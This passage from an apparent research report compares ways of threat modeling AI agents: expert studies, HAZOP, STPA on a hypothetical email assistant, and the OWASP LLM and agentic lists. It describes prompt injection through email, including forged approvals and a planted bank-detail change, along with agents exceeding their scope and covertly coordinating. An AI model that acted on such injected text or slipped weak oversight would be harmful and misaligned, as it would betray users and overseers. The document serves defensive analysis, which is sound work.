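Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity that help sort such cases. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, explore the possibilities that a fixed set of rules allows, or change the rules so that ideas they once excluded become possible. Neither Schneier nor Yudkowsky uses her scheme, so applying it to threats is this report's interpretation.

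Whoever registered donotreply.com combined two ordinary facts, that anyone can buy an unclaimed domain and that mail systems return undelivered messages to the sender's address. A team that asks how someone might tamper with an agent's memory is exploring, and structured methods are good for this because they list places to look. A comment under Schneier's essay gives an example of changing the rules. It says that Schneier heard someone at a conference describe a side-channel attack, which recovers a secret from a device's physical behaviour, such as its power use, without breaking the cipher. He objected that this was cheating, then saw the point. Dropping the rule that every threat needs an attacker is a similar change in AI threat modeling, since it lets a team count an agent that oversteps on its own as a threat.

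The case for imagination is strongest when finding a threat means giving up a rule. Combination is partly mechanical, as Intel's grid shows, although somebody has to decide what goes on each side of the grid. Prompt injection could be either kind of discovery. Someone who knew both SQL injection and language models could find it by combining the two, but someone who had always thought of an email's text as harmless data would have had to give up that rule.

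### How twelve experts worked

Some of the most detailed evidence on how experts look for threats comes from medical devices, where regulators require threat modeling but don't prescribe a method. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, interviewed 12 people who secure such devices for their manufacturers, nine of them with at least ten years' experience. Companies would not share real designs, so the researchers invented three devices based on products with known vulnerabilities:

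- an insulin pump that sets its doses using a glucose monitor
- a robot that a surgeon can operate from a distance
- a laboratory machine that sequences DNA

Each expert saw two of the devices, with data flow diagrams and a simpler drawing of the main functions and connections, and thought aloud about each device for up to 30 minutes. The experts could choose their own methods. If an expert got stuck, the interviewer suggested a situation to consider, such as a software update or a hospital network failure.

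Thompson and colleagues describe what they saw with a two-part model. One part covers work on a single component, where the experts in effect asked the last three of Shostack's four questions, but in no fixed order. They might begin with an attack, a property such as integrity, or harm to a patient. Several began with the remedy. One, on seeing the insulin pump, proposed hardware that would enforce safe limits. Only five experts mentioned elevation of privilege, but all 12 proposed controls on who may do what, so a count of the threats they named may understate what they had considered.

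The other part of the model covers how experts move around the system. Across the 24 reviews (12 experts, two devices each), they took these routes:

| Route through the system | Reviews |
|---|---|
| A mixture of routes, or no visible order | 11 |
| One use of the device at a time, such as performing an operation or installing an update | 6 |
| One component after another | 6 |
| One pair of connected components after another | 1 |

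Half the experts changed their approach between the two devices. Some broke off a review because a threat in one place made them want to check for it elsewhere. All of them said they worked in this ad hoc way in their jobs too.

Many of the experts' ideas came from personal experience. One who knew implanted devices well immediately raised weak encryption on the pump's Bluetooth link. Another knew nothing about surgical robots but suspected open network ports, because manufacturers tend to leave some open for sending out patches. The experts seem to have relied more on memory than imagination, each drawing on a mental list of weaknesses built up over a career. The suspicion about ports could easily go on a shared list.

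The experts' private catalogues of threats had gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to consider whether an attack could harm many patients at once, but only two of the 12 experts raised this possibility. None of the 12 went back to check their own threat model for gaps. Thompson and colleagues recommend that software tools remind people to consider harm to many patients, and a line on a checklist could do the same.

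They also conclude that it is vital to let the process flow freely, and cite psychological research on brainstorming in support. Their interviews can't establish this, because the study had no comparison group that followed a set method and, as they acknowledge, it did not measure how good the resulting threat models were. The experts may do well because they switch strategies or in spite of it. The threats the experts named also matched those from an earlier expert review, so the study is not an example of people discovering new classes of threat. It does cast doubt on whether researchers who apply a method step by step to a test system learn much about how practitioners would use it.

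### Uneven, hard to audit and hard to scale

Even if the security mindset finds threats that lists miss, a firm still needs people who have it. In the sequel, Coral calls the mindset a talent distinct from general intelligence and programming skill, so a firm can't assume that its best engineers have it. In any case, the Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against depending on one gifted person.

A more serious difficulty is checking who has the mindset. According to Coral, people who have it notice when others lack it, but people with only ordinary paranoia may not, so they struggle to hire a competent adviser. Coral compares them to a company that wants its own Steve Jobs and hires someone who is good at pretending to be him. This difficulty also makes the theory hard to test. Coral claims that people with the mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems and that people without it always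 fail if the system is at all complex. Unless someone can identify the mindset before the outcome is known, every failure can be taken as proof that the builders lacked it.

A defender of imagination can reply that audits of structured procedures also have limits, and that written assumptions are arguably easier to check. For example, a reviewer can test whether the login system rejects attempts made less than a second apart.

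Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, describe threat modeling that leaves little to audit. They interviewed 25 open-source developers, almost all of whom thought about threats only when a piece of code seemed to call for it. Some habitually wondered how they would attack the code they were writing, which is close to what Schneier recommends. Others relied on threats they had memorised, and a few applied standard defences without asking what the defences were for. Some kept their notes on threats private, in one case "only on my hard drive". When such a developer leaves, the project may have no record of what they considered.

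About half of the developers thought their ad hoc practices were sufficient, though they accepted that they might miss some threats. It isn't clear whether they were wrong. Kaur and colleagues did not evaluate the practices, but as a small check they used a tool to count vulnerabilities in 32 of the developers' projects. The three projects with more structured processes had 0, 2 and 95 vulnerabilities. Most of the ad hoc projects had none or one, though some had more than 30. The projects differed too much in size and purpose for these counts to show which approach works better.

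One of the developers distrusted formal frameworks after seeing people tick every box and convince themselves that they were secure. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) report a similar worry from interviews with 13 security staff at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees. Threat modeling was rarely compulsory there, because participants feared that developers would lose their enthusiasm and do it only to comply. One expected that people would stop writing things down if it were required. These are reasons to care about motivation, but a motivated team could still work from a checklist.

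Coral, a fictional character, estimates that a secure operating system needs three experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. A novel project that takes security seriously should, according to Coral, expect to need at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less. A firm that wants an email assistant will not commit nearly that much staff or time. Structured methods also have some difficulty with scale. In the Dutch organisations, a member of the security team usually supported each session, and Verreydt and colleagues list scaling among the difficulties that organisations reported.

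A better reply is that only a few people need the rare skill, since everyone else can use what they find. One developer in Kaur and colleagues' study worked on a project run this way. Its security team did the threat modeling with outside auditors and wrote a checklist that every developer used when reviewing code. This arrangement is sensible, but accepting it means dropping the claim that ordinary teams must imagine their own threats, and the resulting view is close to Shostack's.

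### Whether people can learn it

Schneier suspected that the mindset is much harder to teach than a subject like cryptography, so he was interested in a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno tried to teach it. Kohno's students wrote security reviews for a blog, covering everyday things such as traffic lights, smart pill boxes and their own dorms. The car dealership review came from this course.

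Schneier offers the blog as the result and reports no measurements. The posts show that students could notice weaknesses, but not whether they would have missed them before the course, or whether the students who wrote the best posts already had the habit. A proper test would ask similar students, with and without the training, to find threats in systems none of them had seen, and would separate new ideas from threats that any list contains.

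The MIRI dialogue mentions another exercise, an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so students had to find a way to cheat. Coral considers such classes useful for teaching ordinary paranoia but knows of no reliable way to teach the deeper skill. If Coral is right that the deeper skill matters more, these classes teach the less important skill, which is also the one that lists already do more to replace.

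Practitioners also learn from one another. In most of the Dutch organisations, the people who introduced threat modeling had already worked as penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems, and they learned the methods gradually from books and practice. One organisation brought in an outside expert, whom an employee shadowed for three months. The employee said this helped a lot, but that is one person's impression, and few firms could offer such an apprenticeship to every team.

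## The case that imagination can be organised

People who take a position between these two accept that no method supplies ideas, but they think a good method makes people look where they otherwise wouldn't.

The 2020 Threat Modeling Manifesto comes close to this view. It lists "patterns" that help threat modeling and "anti-patterns" that hinder it. One pattern, "Systematic Approach", means applying security knowledge in a structured way so that the results are thorough and reproducible. Another, "Informed Creativity", means leaving room for creativity by including both craft and science. The anti-pattern "Hero Threat Modeler" is the belief, roughly Coral's, that threat modeling depends on innate ability or a unique mindset.

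The two patterns are compatible if structure determines where a team looks and creativity determines what it finds there, but they conflict over reproducibility. A third pattern, "Varied Viewpoints", calls for a diverse team, presumably because different people notice different things. If so, two good teams will produce different lists of threats, and a firm can hope to repeat only the set of questions they ask.

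The writers left this tension for each organisation to resolve. They deliberately avoided prescribing a method, according to SC Magazine's *New manifesto offers CISOs an agile guide to threat modeling*, and they rank people and collaboration above processes and tools. The patterns come from their own experience, so they are informed advice rather than measured results.

### Making imagination routine

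The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its report on the September 2001 attacks, calls it "crucial to find a way of routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Several people had thought of using aircraft as weapons before the attacks.

In August 1999, analysts at the US aviation regulator included a "suicide hijacking operation" in a short list of scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, also worried about the danger from aircraft, and attributed his concern more to Tom Clancy's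 novels than to intelligence warnings.

The Commission thought that the government had failed to work these ideas through. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed methods with four steps in common:

1. Think about how a surprise attack might be launched.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange an earlier warning.

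The Commission believed that if analysts had done this from the enemy's point of view, they would soon have seen that the terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for. In July 2001 the FBI reported possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested a man for suspicious behaviour at a Minnesota flight school. Neither affected the warning system.

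The first of the four steps is as open as Shostack's "What can go wrong?", so someone still has to think of an attack using aircraft. The routine helps most in the later steps, which turn an idea into something an organisation can check. The Commission found that the methods "were not really tried" against al Qaeda, so this benefit is unproven. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat warnings. An organisation that makes imagination routine will have more scenarios to choose from, and may choose the wrong ones to act on.

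### Open prompts and HAZOP

A checklist item names a threat, and the team decides whether it applies. For example, "Does this flow have a defence against replay?" is a good question for people who already know what replay is. An open prompt names a part of the system and a way events might depart from the plan, and the team has to identify the threat. STRIDE's categories fall somewhere between the two.

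HAZOP (hazard and operability study) has used open prompts since the 1970s, first in the chemical industry. For each part of a process, the team states what should happen and combines that intention with a fixed set of guide words. "More" applied to temperature gives "temperature too high", and "reverse" applied to flow gives a product running backwards through a pipe. The team then looks for the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each deviation. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, writes that the purpose of a guide word is "to stimulate imaginative ideas and initiate discussions".

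Suppose the firm with the email assistant tries this on one intention: the agent reads an incoming message to get the information it needs to draft a reply.

| Guide word | Meaning | A deviation the team could write down |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing intended happens | The agent can't open an attachment and replies as if there were none |
| Part of | Only some of the intention is achieved | It reads the start of a long contract and misses the cancellation clause |
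| Late | Something happens later than expected | It reads a customer's cancellation after confirming the order |
| As well as | The intention is achieved, with additions | It takes in the facts and also a line that the sender hid from human readers |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | It uses the message for some purpose other than information |

The last two rows bring the team very close to prompt injection without anyone having named it, but an engineer who thought of emails as material to summarise might still answer "other than" with "it summarises the wrong message" and go on to the next row. The person filling in this table also knew the answer beforehand. Still, the question "What else might the agent do with this text?" would have helped a team in 2021 more than any entry on a list of attacks known then.

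The number of questions grows quickly. Guiochet's example is a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients to stand. The task of standing up has nine conditions, one of which is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations. For example, applying "no" to the robot's position gives a case where the patient tries to stand with the robot in the wrong place and falls. Guiochet acknowledges that analysts interpret guide words differently, that adapting the words to a new field takes expertise, and that a study's success depends greatly on the analyst and on how the team works together.

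*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that HAZOP users also assume a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. Some accidents, however, happen while every part does what its designers intended.

### STPA, step by step

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was probably an accident of that kind. A presentation from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, describes how sensors on the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown to the software. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software had started running early to even out the load on the processor. It registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed.

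System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on such accidents. The analyst looks for ways harm could come from the commands that parts of a system give one another, whether those parts are people, teams or programs. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives directions for people using the method on a real project for the first time.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first names the outcomes it will not accept. For the email assistant, these could be confidential information reaching an outsider (L1), the firm being held to a promise nobody meant to make (L2), and a customer or supplier suffering because a message never came (L3). A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Three hazards follow:

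- **H1:** a message leaves the firm with information its recipient should not have (L1).
- **H2:** a message leaves the firm without an employee's approval (L1, L2).
- **H3:** an approved message does not go out when the recipient needs it (L3).

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, such as "no message may leave the firm without an employee's approval".

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom, with commands going down the page and feedback coming up. The employee is at the top and gives the agent requests and approvals. The agent gives the mail tool one command, "send message". Drafts, summaries and questions go back up to the employee.

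This drawing shows two gaps that were easy to miss in the data flow diagram. The mail tool returns nothing to the agent, so the agent can't tell whether a message went out. Approvals reach the agent but not the mail tool, so the model alone decides whether a draft has been approved. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "Perfect Representation" as an anti-pattern because a second drawing may show different problems.

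**Unsafe control actions.** The team then checks each command against the four types of hazardous control set out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013). A command may be missing when safety requires it, be unsafe when given, come too early or too late, or stop too soon or last too long.

| "Send message" is unsafe when | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| the agent does not give it | An employee approves an order for urgent parts and the agent leaves it in the drafts | H3 |
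| the agent gives it | The agent sends a draft that the employee had only asked to see | H2 |
| the agent gives it too early or too late | An approved quotation goes out before the attached terms have been corrected | H1 |
| it stops too soon or goes on too long | A notice of new prices reaches 90 of 200 customers, or reminders continue after the customer has paid | H3, H2 |

The fourth row doesn't easily fit a single email, because sending one takes only a moment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) restricts questions about duration to continuous actions, so a team could reasonably leave the row blank unless the assistant sends a series of messages.

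**Causal scenarios.** Finally the team works out why each unsafe command might occur. Thomas's slides explain that a controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and that accidents often happen when this model is wrong. The agent in the second row believes it has approval. It might believe so for any of these reasons:

- The employee saw two drafts and replied "yes, that's fine", meaning one of them.
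- The agent lost the instruction to wait, as OpenClaw apparently did in Summer Yue's inbox.
- A colleague's earlier approval, saved in the agent's memory, looked as though it covered this case too.
- A stranger's email contained a sentence telling the agent that the draft had been approved.

Only the last of these involves an attacker. The team found the other three by asking about a command, without imagining anyone who wished the firm harm. One safeguard addresses all four. The mail tool refuses to send a message unless the employee has approved that text for that recipient, and the approval is stored in a record the model can't write to. A team that had thought of only the first two reasons would have chosen the same safeguard, which would also have protected against the other two.

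The best argument for the middle position seems to be that blocking a hazard may also protect people from causes they never imagined, which fixing threats one at a time does not do. Blocking a hazard resembles Coral's advice to remove an assumption instead of listing the ways it could fail, but it is easier to do.

A system this small takes modest effort to analyse. With requests, approvals and "send message" as the commands, there are 3 × 4 = 12 questions, compared with 46 for STRIDE. The answers take longer, because each unsafe command needs its own set of causes.

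### STPA on real designs and imagined laboratories

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider an agent similar to the email assistant. It resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In their opening example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent's email to colleagues then reveals the appointment, even though there was no attacker and each tool worked as intended.

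The adapted version of STPA starts with the people affected and what they value. For an agent that manages events and emails attendees, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. This leads to a rule that an email must leave out data private to anyone other than its recipient. The other attendees value prompt notice, so a delay is also a loss, and a second rule requires the agent to email each attendee immediately after any change to an event. A security team would probably have written only the first rule, since failing to send an email rarely looks like a security problem.

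Doshi and colleagues then described the tools and rules in Alloy, a language that lets a computer search a design for violations. The search quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were left out. Once they were included, it found no violation in any sequence of steps up to the length it examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result applies to a model of the design, not a working agent, and assumes that private data is labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues also started with this leak as their example, so the result is weak evidence that another team would have discovered it.

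Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent inside an AI company. Without access to a real company, they built a generic one from public documents. They defined six losses and eight hazards, and modelled three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe command they highlight is ordering the agent to stop only after it has done damage. The staff might have spotted the problem in time but waited for a decision, or the warning might have sat in a queue.

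Carlucci and colleagues paired STPA with two related methods. By reading companies' published safety frameworks for gaps, they found a named role with authority to extend an agent's deployment before an audit, but none with authority to cut it back. By tracing how everyday work varies, they found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of this. The researchers stress that they have not confirmed these problems inside real companies. They also decline to rank their findings because they lack data on how often such things occur.

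*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a research agent with access to a company's secrets and finds organisational causes of harm as well as technical ones, including commercial pressure to put off a shutdown. It also gives a rare figure for the effort STPA takes. In a Google pilot on the reliability of an online service, not AI, two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made with the incidents already known, and five months is far longer than most teams would spend on an email assistant. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* says the company is adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

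Incident records give some reason to look at systems this way. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reports of agents that exceeded their limits. In 20 of them, the agent's surroundings let the out-of-scope action take effect, so the harm came from an agent's persistent behaviour combined with loose boundaries. Blocked attempts are less likely to be reported as incidents, which makes this proportion less striking. The finding still suggests that a team can intervene in an agent's surroundings even if it can't change how the model behaves.

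### Cards, premortems and mixed teams

Few teams will run a full STPA, but they can organise a search with less work, for example by dealing out the prompts as cards. Shostack designed the game Elevation of Privilege at Microsoft. It has a suit for each STRIDE letter, and players take turns to put down a card and explain how its threat applies to the system under review. Most cards describe a known kind of problem, but a player who holds an ace must come up with a threat that the other cards don't list. OWASP's Cornucopia works in a similar way, but its cards mostly describe particular attacks on web applications, so it is closer to a catalogue.

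The Security Cards are more open because they leave players to put the attack together. Tamara Denning, Batya Friedman and Tadayoshi Kohno, whose security course Schneier wrote about, made them at the University of Washington. The 42 cards cover the human impact of an attack and the adversary's motives, resources and methods. One motive is convenience. For the email assistant, that card might suggest an employee who is tired of approving replies and tells the agent that it may approve its own. A team that pictured only criminals would miss this employee because he isn't malicious.

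A premortem changes the question people are asked rather than the material. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts it with the usual meeting, where people say what might go wrong. In a premortem, the team supposes that the project has already failed and explains what did go wrong. The firm might say, "It is October next year and we have switched the assistant off for good. Why?" People write down their reasons alone before reading them out in turn.

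Part of the appeal is that someone with doubts about a popular project can voice them without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been asked for reasons it failed. McDermott (2023) recalls a kickoff meeting that Klein ran when McDermott was a new graduate. She felt pressure to say something clever, but she remembers the exercise for getting everyone talking.

The evidence for imagining that an event has already happened is weaker than its reputation suggests. A reprint of Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* cites 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that the technique improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for outcomes by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature "thin" and notes that this is the only research Klein cites.

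The 1989 experiments support a narrower claim. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington separately varied whether an event was set in the past or the future and whether people were told it was certain. Timing made little difference, but certainty had a large effect, and people who were told the event was certain gave longer explanations with more concrete episodes. More reasons help a team making a list, but a longer explanation is not necessarily more correct. To get the benefit, a facilitator should probably insist that the failure happened and worry less about when it is set.

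*Prototypical prospection* (2012) offers a possible reason why looking back might still help. People picture future events as more typical than past ones, and the paper suggests that this is partly because real history constrains how they picture the past. A premortem imagines a failure that never happened, so there is no real history to constrain the picture, and the benefit may not carry over. People who explain an imagined outcome also tend to consider it more likely afterwards, so a team should not estimate the probability of each threat in the same session.

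Mixed teams are the other common recommendation. Brook Schoenfield, one of the Manifesto's writers, told SC Magazine that even people who talk to customers need to understand threat modeling. The practice is long established in HAZOP, where a multidisciplinary team usually does the work in brainstorming sessions, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). At the firm with the assistant, other staff would know things that don't appear on the engineer's diagram. A salesperson would know that two customers pay different prices for the same goods and would be furious to find out. A lawyer would know that a friendly "yes, that works" may amount to accepting an offer.

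### Talking together or writing alone

Asking these people to call out ideas around a table is a poor way to use them. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block at Yale compared 12 groups of four, who brainstormed aloud, with 48 people who worked alone. They divided the 48 into sets of four and combined each set's ideas into one list, counting duplicates once. The combined lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups produced.

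Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe investigated the cause in 1987. Their experiments most strongly supported the explanation that only one person in a group can speak at a time, over laziness or fear of looking foolish. In one experiment, they put people in separate rooms and allowed each to speak only while the others were silent. These people produced far fewer ideas, even though they were working alone. While people wait for a turn, they forget ideas or stop having new ones.

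This research used tasks such as listing the consequences of having an extra thumb. These tasks didn't require specialist knowledge, such as a salesperson's knowledge of prices, so the experiments can't show that threat modelers should avoid meetings. They do support having people write their own answers to a prompt before comparing them. They also don't count against the free-flowing process that Thompson and colleagues recommend, because that process concerns how one expert moves around a system rather than how several people take turns speaking.

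### Who answers, and who draws

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, on Google's reliability site, an engineer recalls a senior colleague's advice to put on an "evil" hat and throw the unexpected at a chip. The advice left open how to come up with the unexpected and where to start looking. STPA is fairly good at showing where to start. Theo Klein (2025), who works on reliability at Google, opened a talk by asking the audience why a faulty service would *not* be rolled back, which is the first of STPA's four questions about a command. People could start answering at once, but they had to think of the reasons themselves.

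His slides describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss", a claim few of its users in AI would make. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory, and expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which they think make judgements open to audit but don't remove them. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the method is arbitrary, but it implies that the method isn't reproducible in the sense Yskout and colleagues wanted.

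STPA also takes skill. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Finding causes seems to be especially hard. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal version of that step, partly for new practitioners "who may get stuck". Amber got stuck in a similar way in Coral's exercise.

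What the team leaves out of the drawing matters at least as much. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to help people carry out STPA. The researchers included the tool itself in the drawing and found hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors, or a doctored system description steering the analysis. An analyst who treated the tool as a neutral instrument would have had no reason to look for either. The drawing of the email assistant similarly omits the vendor, who can replace the model overnight. Carlucci and colleagues point out that safeguards tuned to one model may not suit its successor. A firm that had drawn the vendor as a controller would have asked what happens if an update comes at the wrong time.

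Prompt injection is a harder case. In the control structure above, the team drew mail from correspondents as information rather than commands, because that is how everyone thinks of mail. To draw a command arrow from a stranger to the agent, the team would already have to know that the agent might obey instructions in mail, which is what the analysis was supposed to find out. The approval check on the mail tool would still block an injected order to send the price list, provided the employee read the draft before approving it.

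But the check protects only the command it is attached to. Suppose the injected sentence tells the agent to note down that a supplier's bank details have changed. The agent sends nothing, so the mail tool has nothing to block, and weeks later an employee approves an ordinary payment letter with the wrong account number. A team would have asked the four questions about the note if it had drawn "write a note" as a command to future sessions, but not if it had drawn the memory as a place to keep things.

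## What OWASP's lists and guides supply

A team that has drawn incoming mail as just information in its diagram could still learn about prompt injection from someone else's list. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, has published lists of common software risks for more than twenty years, and many programmers know its Top 10 web application risks. Its GenAI Security Project now publishes similar lists for language models and agents. OWASP (2026) reports more than 30,000 project members, but that figure counts members on LinkedIn. Hundreds of experts contributed to the latest list.

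### What each document is for

OWASP has several documents on AI, and they help with different parts of the search for threats.

| Document | Latest version | What a team gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, August 2026 | Ten classes of threat to an application that uses a language model |
| Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations | 1.1, December 2025 | A fuller set of threats to agents, with a way of choosing among them |
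| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | First edition, December 2025 | Ten priorities from that fuller set |
| Multi-Agentic System Threat Modelling Guide | 1.0, April 2025 | Worked examples with several agents |
| AI Exchange | Revised continuously | Threats at each stage of a system's life, and steps for analysing risk |

*Threats and Mitigations* comes closest to a structured method. OWASP introduces it as the first in a series of guides. It includes a reference architecture for agents, example threat models and a "taxonomy navigator", which asks a team questions about its agent, such as whether it plans its own steps, keeps a memory, uses tools or depends on people's approval. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats. The STRIDE chart works in a similar way, but it links threats to the types of part in a diagram rather than to the features of an agent. According to Elevate Consult, a consultancy,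 the taxonomy also covers office assistants connected to a user's email and files, so the firm with the email assistant has an example close to its own system.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to systems in which several agents work together, using MAESTRO's layers. One of its cases is an agent that handles expense claims. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies*, part of an independent playbook derived from the guide, warns that the cases are plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

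The taxonomy began with 15 core threats, and the playbook from Agentic Threat Modeling adds another 32, sorted by layer. Even so, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes failures that OWASP's taxonomy did not model, including agents that coordinate covertly and agents that pass on more authority than they should. Such failures can matter even to a firm with one assistant. If a supplier also has an assistant that answers its mail, the two agents will be writing to each other, even though neither firm set out to build a system with several agents.

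The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, divides threats into those that arrive through use of the model, those that arise during its development, and those against the running system. In its risk analysis, a team first works out which threats apply, partly by asking who trains the model and what data it handles. The team then estimates likelihood and impact, chooses a treatment and decides who is responsible for it. The firm with the email assistant bought its model, so protecting the original training data is the vendor's job, but the firm still has to find out whether the vendor does it. A top ten can't divide up the work this way because it isn't tailored to who built each part of a system.

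### How a threat gets onto a list

For OWASP's first LLM list, in 2023, contributors wrote up 43 threats and reduced them to ten over several rounds of voting. Some of those left out were probably variants of the ten chosen. But the limit of ten is a convention, so a threat's absence is weak evidence that a team can ignore it.

OWASP ranked the list's entries by judgement alone until 2026, when it also counted incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then built classifiers to read them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

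The vote kept three quarters of the weight, and the incidents got one quarter. The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), said that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of the people doing the work. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence differed widely.

The vote and the incident data differed most on two entries. Voters put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The published weights don't fully explain how it stayed first. If OWASP had applied them to rank positions, with the lowest score ranking first, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it was first in the vote and no better than eleventh by incidents.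 Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and incidents agreed, would have scored 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 if it was second on both, and would have taken first place. So either the margin of the vote counted as well as the order, or the project leads made some allowance for the low number of incidents.

They attribute the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security testing, treats this as the main reason the entry kept its place. The explanation may well be right, but the low count has other possible causes. For example, someone who reports an injection that ended in a leak may describe only the leak. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to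 detect them. If so, there should be more successful attacks on record, unless safeguards outside the model are stopping them. Figures for blocked attempts would help to settle this, since there should be many if defenses explain the low count.

The other entry was misinformation, which the 2026 list defines as false or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision or an automated step. It ranked near the top in the count of actual incidents, but voters placed it near the bottom. The voters were mostly people who attack and defend systems for a living, and they seem to have overlooked failures that involve no attacker, such as a model making up a delivery date. STRIDE has the same blind spot. The incident count partly corrected for this, which I think is the best argument for the new procedure, though misinformation rose only from ninth place to seventh.

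The agentic list relied on review more than on counting. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. They present the entries as a response to incidents and insist that "these are not theoretical risks", but they name an example for only six of the ten. They name none for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Those four may still belong on the list, since a team would rather hear of a threat before it causes a well-known incident, but the evidence for them is of a different kind.

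OWASP revises its list slowly compared with how fast the technology changes. The 2025 edition is dated November 2024 (OWASP, 2024), and the next came out in August 2026, more than 20 months later. OWASP filled part of the gap with its agentic documents, but ten months passed between the first agentic taxonomy and the agentic top ten.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions compared

The 2026 edition kept all ten entries, moved eight and renamed one. The last column of the table follows DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), which describes how OWASP arranges the entries in three concentric rings, from the points where an attack enters to the harm at the centre.

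| Entry in 2026 | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Place in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Entry point |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Impact |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Amplifier |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Entry point |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Entry point |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Impact |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Impact |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Amplifier |
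| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Amplifier |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Amplifier |

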